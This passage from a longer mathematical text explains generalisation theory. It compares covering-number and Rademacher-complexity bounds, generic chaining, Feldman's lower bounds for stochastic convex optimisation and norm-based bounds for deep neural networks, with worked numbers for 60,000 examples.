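A largest possible set of such functions is also an ε-cover, so log N(ε) ≤ nĜ²/(c²ε²). *From Gauss to Kolmogorov* (2018) pairs this inequality with Dudley's integral, which bounds Ĝ from above.

For linear predictors, the same calculation as for signs gives Ĝ ≤ B/√n. Sudakov's inequality then gives log N(ε) ≤ (B/ε)²/c². This lacks the logarithm in Maurey's count, so bounding complexity can give a better bound on the covering number than explicit counting does.

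Replacing the normal variables with signs can increase the complexity by at most a constant factor. Bednorz and Latała (2013), in *On the boundedness of Bernoulli processes*, use the fact that the average of |gᵢ| is √(2/π) to show that R̂ ≤ √(π/2) · Ĝ, or about 1.25 Ĝ. However, the replacement can reduce the complexity by a logarithmic factor. Consider 60,000 functions, each equal to 1 on its own training example and 0 on the others. The largest of 60,000 normal variables averages about 4.3, whereas the largest of 60,000 signs is practically always 1. Sudakov's inequality therefore fails for signs unless we add a condition, such as a limit on the individual function values.

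Bednorz, Martynek and Meller (2026) generalise this example in *Dudley-type bound for stationary Bernoulli processes*. With M separate blocks of m signs each, the largest absolute block sum averages on the order of the smaller of m, which is the most that m signs can add up to, and √(m log(eM)), which is what normal variables would give. Signs therefore behave like normal variables once each block has more than about log M members.

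The loss is never worse than the largest |gᵢ|, because contraction allows us to replace every |gᵢ| with the maximum. Hence

Ĝ ≤ √( 2 log(2n) ) · R̂,

and the factor is 4.8 for n = 60,000. Together with Sudakov's inequality, this limits log N(ε) to a constant times n log n · R̂²/ε².

Now put this count into the truncated integral with α = R̂. The integrand is proportional to 1/ε, so integrating adds one more logarithm. If the class contains −f whenever it contains f, then R̂ is at least r/√(2n), and that logarithm is at most of order log n. The best truncated Dudley bound, D, therefore satisfies

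R̂ ≤ D ≤ C (log n)^(3/2) R̂

for some constant C. So a class whose Rademacher complexity does not grow with p also has covers on the sample that do not grow with p, and the reverse holds too. The usual contrast between the two methods reflects the choice of distance and not the use of covers.

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, establish a similar equivalence through the fat-shattering dimension, using R̄, the largest value of R̂ over all samples of size n. They bound covers by the fat-shattering dimension, and then show that

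fat(γ) ≤ 4nR̄²/γ² for γ > R̄.

To see why, take the inputs that the class γ-shatters and repeat each one until the sample has about n examples. The signs within each group of copies typically have a sum of the order of the square root of the group's size. Some function in the class matches the majority sign of every group by a margin of γ, so its correlation with the signs is at least of order γ√(fat(γ)/n), and this correlation cannot exceed R̄. For linear predictors, the inequality gives fat(γ) ≤ 4(B/γ)², four times the direct bound.

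These conversions are useful because some proof steps are easier with covers. Srebro and colleagues study losses whose slope changes gradually, such as the squared loss. Such a loss is nearly flat near its minimum of zero, so models with small training loss can be covered with fewer representatives. To use this property, Srebro and colleagues convert Rademacher complexity into covers and then convert back. For a model that fits the data perfectly, their bound has the same form as the squared-loss bound in the previous section, but with (log n)³ in place of (log n)⁴ and a constant that they prove only to be below 100,000.

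### Where Dudley's integral is too large

Even with exact covering numbers, Dudley's integral can exceed the true complexity by more than a constant factor. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) points out that this happens even for sets as ordinary as ellipsoids. The linear class is one such case, because the output vectors of all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B form an ellipsoid.

Let b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … be the ellipsoid's semi-axes in the sample norm. Up to constant factors,

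Ĝ is ( b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + … )^(1/2) / √n,

Dudley's integral is ( b₁ + √2 b₂ + √4 b₄ + √8 b₈ + … ) / √n.

We can group the axes into consecutive blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on. A block's size is the square root of the sum of its squared semi-axes, which is about 2^(j/2)·b for a block of 2ʲ axes with typical semi-axis b. The true complexity scales with the square root of the sum of the squared block sizes, while Dudley's integral scales with the sum of the sizes. If the kth semi-axis bₖ is proportional to 1/√k, all the blocks are about the same size. With 60,000 axes there are 16 blocks, so the sum is about 16 times the size of one block, while the square root of the sum of squares is only about 4 times that size.

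The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the ratio by the square root of the number of blocks, so Dudley's integral loses at most a factor of order √log n for linear predictors. The earlier bound had a full factor of log n because it used the worst-case count (B/ε)² at every scale, although no single sample reaches the worst case at all scales.

The ℓ1 ball is another example. Dudley's integral gives a redundant factor of log n there, according to *Generic chaining and the l1-penalty* (2012). The direct calculation in the previous section avoids this factor.

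The integral is too large because it takes the worst function separately at each scale, and in an ellipsoid the worst function changes with the scale. A predictor with all its weight along the longest axes is hard to approximate at coarse scales but easy to approximate at fine ones. The norm limit prevents any predictor from being hard to approximate at every scale.

### Generic chaining

Michel Talagrand's generic chaining takes the worst case only once, after adding up the scales. In the notation of van Handel (2015), in *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity*, choose sets T₀, T₁, T₂, … such that Tₖ has fewer than 2^(2^k) members, and let d(f, Tₖ) be the distance from f to the nearest member of Tₖ. Then compare

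γ₂ = inf sup over f of Σₖ 2^(k/2) d(f, Tₖ),

Dudley's sum = inf Σₖ 2^(k/2) sup over f of d(f, Tₖ),

where inf means the best choice of the sets. Talagrand proved that the expected supremum of any Gaussian process equals γ₂ up to constant factors. With Euclidean distance between output vectors, this determines nĜ.

Covering numbers alone could not provide such a formula because, as van Handel notes, two sets can have comparable covering numbers at every scale and yet very different Gaussian suprema. Dudley's integral is accurate when the set looks the same from each of its points. Liu (2025), in *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting*, calls processes on such sets stationary and credits Xavier Fernique with proving this result. Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions*, show that restricting the covers to small neighbourhoods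 does not help either, because the local and global versions of Dudley's bound agree up to constants.

Good sets Tₖ for γ₂ are hard to find. Pathak and Zhivotovskiy say that only a few explicit constructions are known, and quote Talagrand's remark that even ellipsoids are "surprisingly non-trivial". Dudley's integral is still widely used because, as *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) observes, it is easy to compute.

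Several newer methods avoid constructing the sets. For convex classes, van Handel still uses covering numbers but applies them to thinner subsets at each scale, which often gives the correct order. Liu replaces the metric entropy with a rate–distortion function. For a random member Z of the class, this is the least information a description of Z must carry to locate it within a given root-mean-square distance. The resulting integral matches the Gaussian supremum up to constants for every distribution of Z. Liu applies it to ellipsoids with semi-axes k^(−β), where β > 1/2. As β approaches 1/2, the coefficient in the risk bound grows as (2β − 1)^(−1/2), whereas using Dudley's integral directly gives (2β − 1)^(−1).

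### The corresponding theorem for random signs

Generic chaining determines Gaussian complexity up to a constant factor, but Rademacher complexity uses random signs, and the example of 60,000 separate functions shows that the two complexities can differ. One simple way to bound Rademacher complexity is to ignore cancellation, because the correlation of f with any signs is at most the mean of |f(xᵢ)|. Another is to use the Gaussian complexity. Talagrand conjectured that combining these two bounds is always enough to determine Rademacher complexity up to a constant factor, and Bednorz and Latała proved it about 25 years later.

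In the terms used here, their theorem splits the output vector of every f in the class into a sum u + v. The mean absolute value of each u and the Gaussian complexity of the set of all v are both at most a constant times R̂. Chaining therefore accounts for all the cancellation between signs, and u is small without any cancellation. For the 60,000 separate functions, u is the whole function, and its mean absolute value is 1/n, which is almost exactly R̂. The proof is little help in finding the split for a given class.

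In *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem*, Liu and Zadik (2026) give a new proof by relating the supremum to estimating a signal from noisy observations. Their version also covers a random member of the class with a prescribed distribution. An internal OpenAI model has produced another proof, which is short. Liu reports that it uses a comparison between sub-Gaussian and Gaussian vectors.

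## Problems in which both bounds keep the dimension

For linear predictors, a better choice of distance removed the dimension from the covering bound. In some problems no choice of distance or method of proof can remove it, because the largest gap in the class grows with the dimension. Two examples are learning with the class of all Lipschitz functions of d inputs, and optimisation over p parameters when the losses can be any convex Lipschitz functions.

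### All Lipschitz functions on a cube

An elementary counting argument bounds the covering number of the class of all L-Lipschitz functions from the cube [0,1]^d to [−1,1].

For a lower limit, lay a grid over the cube with spacing s slightly above 2ε/L. At each grid point, place a cone-shaped bump of height Ls/2, pointing up or down, that falls to zero at distance s/2. The bumps do not overlap, so we can choose their directions independently, and every choice gives an L-Lipschitz function. Two different choices differ by Ls at some grid point. This is more than 2ε, so no single representative lies within ε of both. The grid has at least (L/2ε)^d points, and therefore

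log N ≥ (L/2ε)^d · log 2.

An upper bound comes from cutting the cube into cells of side ε/(L√d). Within a cell, the function stays within ε/2 of its value at the centre, and rounding the central values to multiples of ε adds an error of at most ε/2. The rounded value changes by at most one step between neighbouring cells, so each cell after the first has at most three possible values, given its neighbour's. The metric entropy is at most about ⌈L√d/ε⌉^d · log 3. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that depends on d, but 1/ε has the exponent d in both.

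Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov published counts of this kind in 1959. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) gives a version that also applies to other input spaces. Up to constants, the logarithm of the number of functions is the number of balls needed to cover the inputs. The metric entropy here is exponential in d, whereas for a ball of parameters it was p times a logarithm. With d = 784, L = 1 and ε = 0.25, the metric entropy has at least 236 digits.

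Measuring distance on the sample does not remove the dependence on dimension. If the training inputs are all at least s apart, functions with a bump of height ±Ls/2 at each input can match any pattern of signs, so R̂ is at least Ls/2. A grid of n points in the cube has spacing at least n^(−1/d), so R̂ is at least (L/2)n^(−1/d).

The upper bound has the same rate. When d is at least 3, chaining turns a metric entropy of order ε^(−d) into a complexity bound of order n^(−1/d). Von Luxburg and Bousquet confirm this rate without using covers. They pair each training input with an input from a second, fresh sample. A 1-Lipschitz function cannot differ across a pair by more than the distance between the two inputs, so the average distance over the pairs limits how much any such function's averages on the two samples can differ. A duality theorem shows that the smallest average distance over all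 pairings equals the largest such difference. For inputs spread evenly over the cube, a fresh input is typically at least of order n^(−1/d) from its nearest training input, because n balls of much smaller radius would fill only a small part of the cube. When d is at least 3, the smallest average distance, multiplied by n^(1/d), tends to a positive constant that depends on d, so the rate from covers is exact. For d = 2, covers give log n/√n, slightly more than the √(log n/n) from pairing.

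| Input coordinates d | n^(−1/d) at n = 60,000 | Increase in data that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10³⁰ times |
| 784 | 0.99 | 10²³⁶ times |

The constant in front of the rate matters too, and in high dimension it is large. Two random inputs in the 784-dimensional cube are typically 11 apart, and among 60,000 of them there is almost certainly no pair within 8. Suppose that every label is +1, and consider the function

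f(x) = max( −1, 1 − D(x)/4 ),

where D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training input. It is Lipschitz with constant only 1/4. On the training inputs it equals 1 and its ramp loss is 0. On nearly every new input it equals −1 and its ramp loss is 1. The largest gap in the class is therefore practically 1, and a bound of 1, though vacuous, is the correct answer to the question that uniform convergence asks.

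### Smaller classes on the same inputs

The linear predictors in the running example are also Lipschitz in the input, with constant 10. On 60,000 perpendicular unit inputs, they can match any pattern of signs, but only with outputs of ±0.041. Any two of these inputs are 1.41 apart, so a general function with the same Lipschitz constant can match any pattern with outputs of ±7. Limiting the slope is therefore much less restrictive than requiring linearity.

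Assuming more smoothness helps only if the functions have many derivatives. Functions with r square-integrable derivatives have metric entropy of order ε^(−d/r), according to estimates collected in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026). The exponent d/r falls below 2, the threshold for the rate n^(−1/2), only when r exceeds d/2. With 784 inputs, this requires at least 393 derivatives.

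Other classes keep the exponent bounded as d grows. One is the variation space of two-layer networks, which Mao and Xu call a Barron space. It contains the sums

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ)

with any number of units, and their limits. Each vector (wₖ, bₖ) has norm 1, and the class limits Σₖ |aₖ| to at most A. Its metric entropy is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), with distance measured as a root mean square over the whole domain. The exponent is 1.992 for d = 784 and stays below 2 for every d.

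To bound the Rademacher complexity of this class, it is enough to consider a single unit with either sign, because weighted averages add no complexity. For inputs of norm at most 1, contraction and the linear calculation give R̂ ≤ 2√2·A/√n. With A = 10 and n = 60,000, R̂ is at most 0.12 and the gap at most 0.25, whatever the input dimension or number of units. Mao and Xu argue that the dimension-free approximation rates of shallow networks likewise reflect a smaller class of target functions, not an advantage of the architecture.

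Von Luxburg and Bousquet give a similar example inside the Lipschitz class. They take weighted sums of distances to fixed points, f(x) = Σₖ aₖ‖x − qₖ‖, with Σₖ |aₖ| at most 1. Describing one term only requires locating qₖ, so the entropy now contains the logarithm of the number of balls that cover the cube instead of the number itself. The rate becomes 1/√n, and d remains only in the constant.

The data can also have fewer dimensions than coordinates. In *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013) designed a Lipschitz classifier whose accuracy depends on the doubling dimension of the data points. The doubling dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of half the radius needed to cover any ball of points. If the relevant dimension of MNIST is about 10, as in the estimates that Bubeck and Sellke cite, the table's third row from the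 bottom applies, and n^(−1/d) is 0.33 instead of 0.99. Halving the bound would still take about a thousand times as much data.

An architecture in which each unit receives only a small part of the input can have a similar effect. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks at parameter values where gradient descent with a given step size is stable. For fully connected networks, earlier generalisation guarantees based on this stability become vacuous when the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere. If each unit receives only a patch of fixed size, the bound on the generalisation gap is close to n^(−1/6) for large d. This improvement depends on the patches, because when a hyperplane can separate individual patches from all the others, a network can meet the same stability condition and still fit any labels.

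### Arbitrary convex losses

The second problem is stochastic convex optimisation. The learner chooses a vector w in the unit ball of p-dimensional space, and each example defines a loss that is convex and 1-Lipschitz in w but otherwise arbitrary. The aim is to bring the expected loss within ε of its minimum. Linear prediction with a convex loss is a special case.

The volume count gives uniform convergence with about p/ε² examples, up to a logarithm. Feldman (2016) proved in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this many are necessary. His construction uses the fact that a p-dimensional space has room for only p mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many in p that are far from parallel.

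The 2^p vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/√p have length 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of them whose inner product with a given one exceeds 1/2 is at most exp(−p/8). We pick vectors one at a time, discarding those whose inner product with an earlier pick exceeds 1/2. Each pick removes at most that share of the original vectors, so we can collect a set U of at least exp(p/8) vectors, which is more than 2^(p/6). Any two vectors in U have an inner product of at most 1/2.

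An example in this problem is a random subset S of U, which includes each member with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The loss is

f(w, S) = max( 1/2, largest value of v·w over v in S ).

A maximum of linear functions with slope at most 1 is convex and 1-Lipschitz, so the loss is admissible. At a member u of U, the loss is u·u = 1 if S contains u. Otherwise, every v in S has v·u ≤ 1/2, and the loss is 1/2. The expected loss at u is therefore 3/4. The lowest possible expected loss is 1/2, which the origin attains.

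A given u is missing from all n training subsets with probability 2^(−n). Since U has at least 2^(p/6) members, the probability that every one of them appears somewhere in the sample is at most

exp(−2^(p/6) · 2^(−n)),

which is at most 0.37 when n ≤ p/6. Otherwise some u never appears. It has a training loss of 1/2, the lowest possible, and an expected loss of 3/4. A learner that minimises the training loss may return it.

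With p = 1,000,000 and n = 60,000, such a vector almost certainly exists, because U has more than 2^166,000 members and each is missing with probability 2^(−60,000). An earlier construction in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) used perpendicular directions and so required p to exceed 2^n. Feldman's construction needs only 360,000 parameters for 60,000 examples.

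The same problem also gives the full p/ε². The training loss at u is 1/2 plus half the fraction of training subsets that contain u. That fraction behaves like the share of heads in n fair coin tosses, so it falls 2ε below one half with probability of about 2^(−cnε²) for some constant c. The fractions for different members of U are independent, so at least one probably falls that far unless n is at least of order p/ε². As with the coin-tossing classifiers, the union bound is nearly tight here.

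Feldman shows that versions of the problem with smooth losses, or with losses computable in time proportional to p, still need a number of examples proportional to p. Adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights does not help either. If the losses are bounded but not Lipschitz, minimising the training loss can fail for any number of examples even when p = 2.

### Why contraction does not remove p

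The Rademacher bound is no better than the covering bound in Feldman's problem. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, almost every draw of signs has a u that belongs to exactly those subsets with sign +1. The loss of u is 1 where the sign is positive and 1/2 where it is negative, so its average correlation with the signs is 1/4. The bound on the gap includes twice this, or 1/2. All losses lie between 1/2 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1/2 in any case, and the bound adds no information. Desymmetrisation guarantees a similar failure for every class whose largest gap is large.

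Contraction works for linear prediction because the loss on an example depends on w only through one number, the score w·x. A loss in Feldman's problem depends on the largest of a huge number of scores v·w, and which score is largest changes with w, so the loss is not a function of any single score.

A version of contraction exists for vector-valued outputs. Applied to w itself, it attaches a separate random sign to each of the p coordinates on each example. The supremum is then the length of a vector with p entries of typical size √n, and the bound is √(2p/n), which grows with p at the same rate as the covering bound.

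The structure of the loss therefore matters more than its convexity. *Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) proves by uniform convergence that, for convex losses of a single linear score, gradient descent with early stopping needs only about 1/ε² examples and as many steps. Uniform convergence over an ordinary norm ball can guarantee learning only with about 1/ε⁴ examples, so the proof uses a ball that depends on the distribution of the data.

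### Learning without uniform convergence

Other algorithms solve every problem in this framework with about 1/ε² examples, for any p. One of them adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss and minimises the sum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use stability to bound the gap of the model it returns, without bounding the gap of any other model.

Let ŵ be the minimiser of the penalised training loss, and let ŵ′ be the minimiser after someone replaces one training example. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so its value at ŵ′ exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖². The two objectives differ in only one of n terms, and each loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the excess is also at most (2/n)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖. Together,

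‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ 4/(λn).

One example can therefore change the loss of the returned model by at most 4/(λn), and this also limits the model's average gap. The penalty itself costs at most λ/2. On average over samples, the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

λ/2 + 4/(λn),

which equals √(8/n) for the best λ. At n = 60,000 this is 0.012.

In Feldman's problem with a million parameters, the same 60,000 examples leave some model with a gap of at least 1/4. The uniform bound is vacuous but close to tight, since no uniform bound could be below 1/4. Yet this learner comes within 0.012 of the best expected loss, and in this problem it returns the origin, which is exactly optimal. So although learnability and uniform convergence are equivalent in supervised learning, they are not equivalent for general convex losses.

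Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the penalty does not work by restricting the learner to a smaller class. In their example, the task is to locate the centre of a distribution when a random half of each data point's coordinates is hidden. In enough dimensions, uniform convergence fails even over a ball of tiny radius. No single radius suits every distribution either, because the radius must shrink to zero if the centre is the origin and tend to 1 if the centre is a unit vector.

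### The cost of minimising the training loss

Uniform convergence also requires more examples than a minimiser of the training loss needs. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that every minimiser succeeds with about p/ε + 1/ε² examples. Feldman had already shown that some minimisers need this many. The p/ε term appears when each subset includes a given u with probability 2ε instead of 1/2. The expected loss of a u that is in none of the n sampled subsets is then only ε above the best, but some such u remains until n reaches order p/ε.

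| Requirement | Examples, up to constants and logarithms | With p = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap for every model | p/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Success of every minimiser of the training loss | p/ε + 1/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Success of the best algorithms | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |

The upper bound combines a cover with a calculation that does not involve p. Let w* be the best parameter vector, and suppose for simplicity that it lies inside the ball and the losses are smooth. The loss at w minus the loss at w* is the sum of a linear part, given by the tangent at w*, and a remainder. The remainder is non-negative because the loss is convex. The slope at w* averages to zero over the distribution, so the expected remainder equals the excess loss of w.

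Carmon and colleagues compare the remainder to a biased coin. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one that does so with probability 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but distinguishing probability 2ε from ε takes only about 1/ε. Similarly, if the expected remainder is at least 2ε, its average on the sample falls below ε with probability at most exp(−cεn) for some constant c. A union bound over a cover of about (1/ε)^p points then needs n of order p log(1/ε)/ε. The linear part needs no cover, because the average slope on the sample has length about 1/√n, which limits the linear part for every w at once and accounts for the 1/ε² term.

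These results concern the worst minimiser, which a practical algorithm might avoid. In Feldman's problem, every loss is constant near the origin, so gradient descent started there never moves, and it succeeds. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, built a problem on which gradient descent can fail. It contains several copies of Feldman's directions in perpendicular subspaces, and one gradient step within each copy is enough to reach a bad solution. An extra term in the loss encodes the training set in the current parameters, so that the next gradient can point towards a direction missing from the sample. With the usual step size and n steps, gradient descent needs at least on the order of √p examples.

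Later that year, Livni (2024) raised this to a linear dependence on p in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. With common settings, the error of gradient descent can be of order p/n + 1/√n, the same as for the worst minimiser. These results apply to gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent, which takes one step per example in a single pass, still reaches an error of order 1/√n for any p. Schliserman and colleagues show that it can do so while its training loss stays a constant amount above the minimum.

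### When every minimiser fails

Feldman's problem has a good minimiser, the origin, as well as bad ones. He asked whether a problem's only minimiser could be bad when the dimension p is only proportional to n. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had constructed a problem whose only minimiser was bad, but its dimension was exponential in n, and some points with almost the same training loss generalised well.

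Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, answered the question by constructing, for every n, a problem with p = 6n in which the training loss has exactly one minimiser. With probability at least one half, the minimiser's expected loss exceeds the best possible by a constant independent of n. The same is true of every point whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum.

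The penalised learner still succeeds on this problem, because the stability argument covers every convex Lipschitz loss. It does so without fully minimising the training loss, which may be of order n^(−1/2) above the minimum. For n = 60,000 and ignoring constants, that is 0.004, while the proven failures lie within about 0.00000007 of the minimum. Gradient descent can succeed or fail, depending on the size and number of its steps. With n² very small steps, it is stable and reaches an error of order n^(−1/2) on any problem in this framework. But Burla and Livni prove that it can overfit by a constant amount once the step size multiplied by the number of steps reaches order n^(3/2).

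## Norm-based bounds for neural networks by the two routes

For linear predictors, a generalisation bound can depend on a limit on the weight norm instead of the number of parameters. A network applies several weight matrices in turn, so a norm-based bound has to combine the norms of all its layers. Both proofs handle one layer at a time, with the covering proof starting at the input and the Rademacher proof at the output.

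A network with D layers computes

f(x) = A_D φ( A_{D−1} φ( … φ(A₁x) … ) ),

where A₁, …, A_D are weight matrices and φ is a fixed function applied to each unit's value. Assume that φ is 1-Lipschitz with φ(0) = 0, as it is for ReLU units, and that inputs have norm at most 1. Let h be the width, meaning the largest number of units in any layer.

The bounds use three norms of a weight matrix A. The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The (2,1) norm ‖A‖₂,₁ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the units' weight vectors. The Frobenius norm can be up to √h times the spectral norm, and the (2,1) norm can be up to h times it.

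| Matrix with h = 1,024 | Spectral | Frobenius | (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active unit with a weight vector of length 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank one, spread evenly over all units | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Random entries, scaled to spectral norm 1 | 1 | 16 | 512 |
| Identity | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |

### Covering one layer at a time

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved the best-known covering bound in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For each layer with weight matrix Aᵢ, let sᵢ bound the spectral norm of Aᵢ and let bᵢ bound the (2,1) norm of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. The reference matrix Mᵢ must be chosen independently of the data. It can be zero, the initial weights or, for networks whose layers change their input only slightly, the identity.

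First, cover a single layer. Suppose the vectors entering layer i have root-mean-square length r on the sample. Maurey's sampling argument works for a whole matrix if each draw names an input coordinate, an output unit and a sign. To approximate the layer's outputs to within εᵢ, it needs a cover with

log Nᵢ ≤ ⌈(bᵢr/εᵢ)²⌉ log(2h²).

The earlier layers lengthen the inputs by a factor of at most s₁⋯sᵢ₋₁, so r is at most this product. The later layers enlarge the error εᵢ by a factor of at most sᵢ₊₁⋯s_D. Each combination of representatives for the earlier layers needs its own cover of layer i, so the sizes of the covers multiply and their logarithms add.

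It remains to divide the total error ε among the layers. Let δᵢ be layer i's share, measured at the output, and let S = s₁⋯s_D. Ignoring the rounding up, the total metric entropy is

S² log(2h²) · Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)²/δᵢ², where Σᵢ δᵢ = ε.

The sum is smallest when δᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), which gives

log N(ε) ≤ (S²/ε²) · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )³ · log(2h²).

This has the same form as Maurey's count for linear predictors, with a more complicated quantity in place of the weight norm B. Dudley's integral therefore gives a rate of n^(−1/2), apart from logarithms. With high probability, every network's misclassification rate is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus a confidence term and a term of order R/(γ√n), where

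R = ( Πᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖ ) · ( Σᵢ ( ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The theorem uses the trained network's actual norms, so nobody needs to choose limits on them in advance. It also holds for every margin γ at once.

### How the width comes back

The width h appears explicitly only in a logarithm, but the (2,1) norm can grow with h. If Mᵢ = 0 and every layer resembles the identity, each ratio ‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Aᵢ‖ is h, and R is h·D^(3/2) times the product of the spectral norms. The network has about Dh² parameters, so √p is about h√D. The norm-based bound is therefore larger than √p by a factor of D, before multiplying by the product of the spectral norms.

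Limiting the Frobenius norm in the covering step would not avoid this, because Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's covering lemma would then contain an explicit factor equal to the number of output units, even when the data matrix is the identity. They use the (2,1) norm to help keep explicit factors of width and depth, apart from logarithms, out of the bound. This norm is small when only a few units have long weight vectors or, if it is measured from the reference, when only a few units' weights have moved far from it.

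The bound grows with depth even in the best case. A network with one output cannot have a margin larger than Πᵢ‖Aᵢ‖, since no output is larger than that. When the reference matrices are zero, every ratio in R is at least 1, so R/γ is at least D^(3/2) for any margin the network can reach. For five layers of width 1,024, this minimum is 11.2. With the constants for Dudley's integral from the earlier section on chaining, the bound on the gap then falls below 1 only at about 14 million examples.

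### Counting parameters near the initial weights

Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, combined a parameter count with the distance from initialisation. They assume that every initial matrix Mᵢ has spectral norm 1 and measure the distance as

β = Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖.

If layer i has moved by βᵢ, its spectral norm is at most 1 + βᵢ, and the product of all these factors is at most e^β. Changing one matrix by a small amount therefore changes the output by at most e^β times as much. The parameter cover from the second section turns this Lipschitz constant into a logarithm, so each parameter contributes about β to the metric entropy. For β of at least 5 and a λ-Lipschitz loss with λ ≥ 1, the gap is at most

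C √( ( p(β + log λ) + log(1/ζ) ) / n )

for some constant C. The distances of the layers add up instead of multiplying, so the bound does not grow exponentially with depth if each layer moves by a fixed amount.

In a convolutional layer, the same small filter slides across the whole image, so p counts each filter weight once. Long and Sedghi's bound therefore does not depend on the number of pixels. The (2,1) bound treats the layer as one large matrix with a copy of the filter at every position. In Long and Sedghi's example, doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the main factor in that bound.

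Ledent, Lei and Kloft (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, objected that Long and Sedghi's bound still scales with the number of parameters when the weights are arbitrarily close to their initial values. This is true of the formula above. For β below 5, however, Long and Sedghi also have a bound of

C ( βλ√(p/n) + √(log(1/ζ)/n) ),

whose first term shrinks to zero with β. To cancel the factor √p, the distance β would have to be of order 1/√p.

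### Removing layers from the Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that the units are ReLUs, the network has one output, and each matrix satisfies ‖Aᵢ‖_F ≤ Fᵢ. Write g(x) for the vector that enters layer D−1. The best choice of the last matrix points along the signed sum of the hidden outputs, so

n R̂ ≤ F_D · E sup ‖ Σᵢ σᵢ φ(A_{D−1}g(xᵢ)) ‖.

A ReLU unit's output scales with the length of its weight vector. If aⱼ is the weight vector of unit j and âⱼ is the unit vector in the same direction, the squared length inside the expectation is

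Σⱼ ‖aⱼ‖² ( Σᵢ σᵢ φ(âⱼ·g(xᵢ)) )².

The Frobenius norm limits Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖², so the best choice is to give all of this total to the unit with the largest signed sum. This step removes the dependence on the width.

What remains is the absolute value of one unit's signed sum. It is at most the sum of two terms, one for each sign, and these have the same expectation. This costs a factor of 2. Contraction then removes φ, and the argument moves on to the layer below. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, used this approach to obtain a bound of order

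2^D · F₁⋯F_D / √n.

Even if every Fᵢ is 1, the factor 2^D remains, and with 100 layers it is about 10³⁰. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur (2017) still considered exponential dependence on depth necessary under ordinary ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises the squared weights.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed most of this cost by moving the factors of 2 inside a logarithm. Let Z be the supremum for a given draw of signs, so that nR̂ = E Z. For any λ > 0,

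E Z ≤ (1/λ) log E exp(λZ).

The same steps work inside the exponential, because it is convex and increasing. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but after D layers the bound is

(1/λ) log( 2^D · E exp( λF ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ ) ), where F = F₁⋯F_D.

The logarithm turns 2^D into D log 2. The length ‖Σᵢσᵢxᵢ‖ averages at most √n and rarely strays far above its mean, since changing one sign changes it by at most 2. The whole expression is therefore at most

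D log 2/λ + λF²n/2 + F√n.

Choosing the best λ and dividing by n gives

R̂ ≤ F ( √(2D log 2) + 1 ) / √n.

The factor for depth falls from 32 to 3.6 for five layers, and from about 10³⁰ to 12.8 for 100 layers. In the best case considered above, with γ = 1 and every layer having Frobenius norm 1, the bound on the gap for five layers and 60,000 examples is 0.036. In the same case, the covering bound becomes informative only with 14 million examples.

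The drawback is the product of Frobenius norms, which can exceed the product of spectral norms by a factor of h^(D/2), or about 34 million for five layers of width 1,024. Golowich and colleagues prove that limiting only the spectral norms does not remove the dependence on the width h. For some data and some loss, the Rademacher complexity of such a class is at least of order √h·Πᵢsᵢ/(γ√n). In general, a bound must also include the product of the norms, whichever of these norms the class limits.

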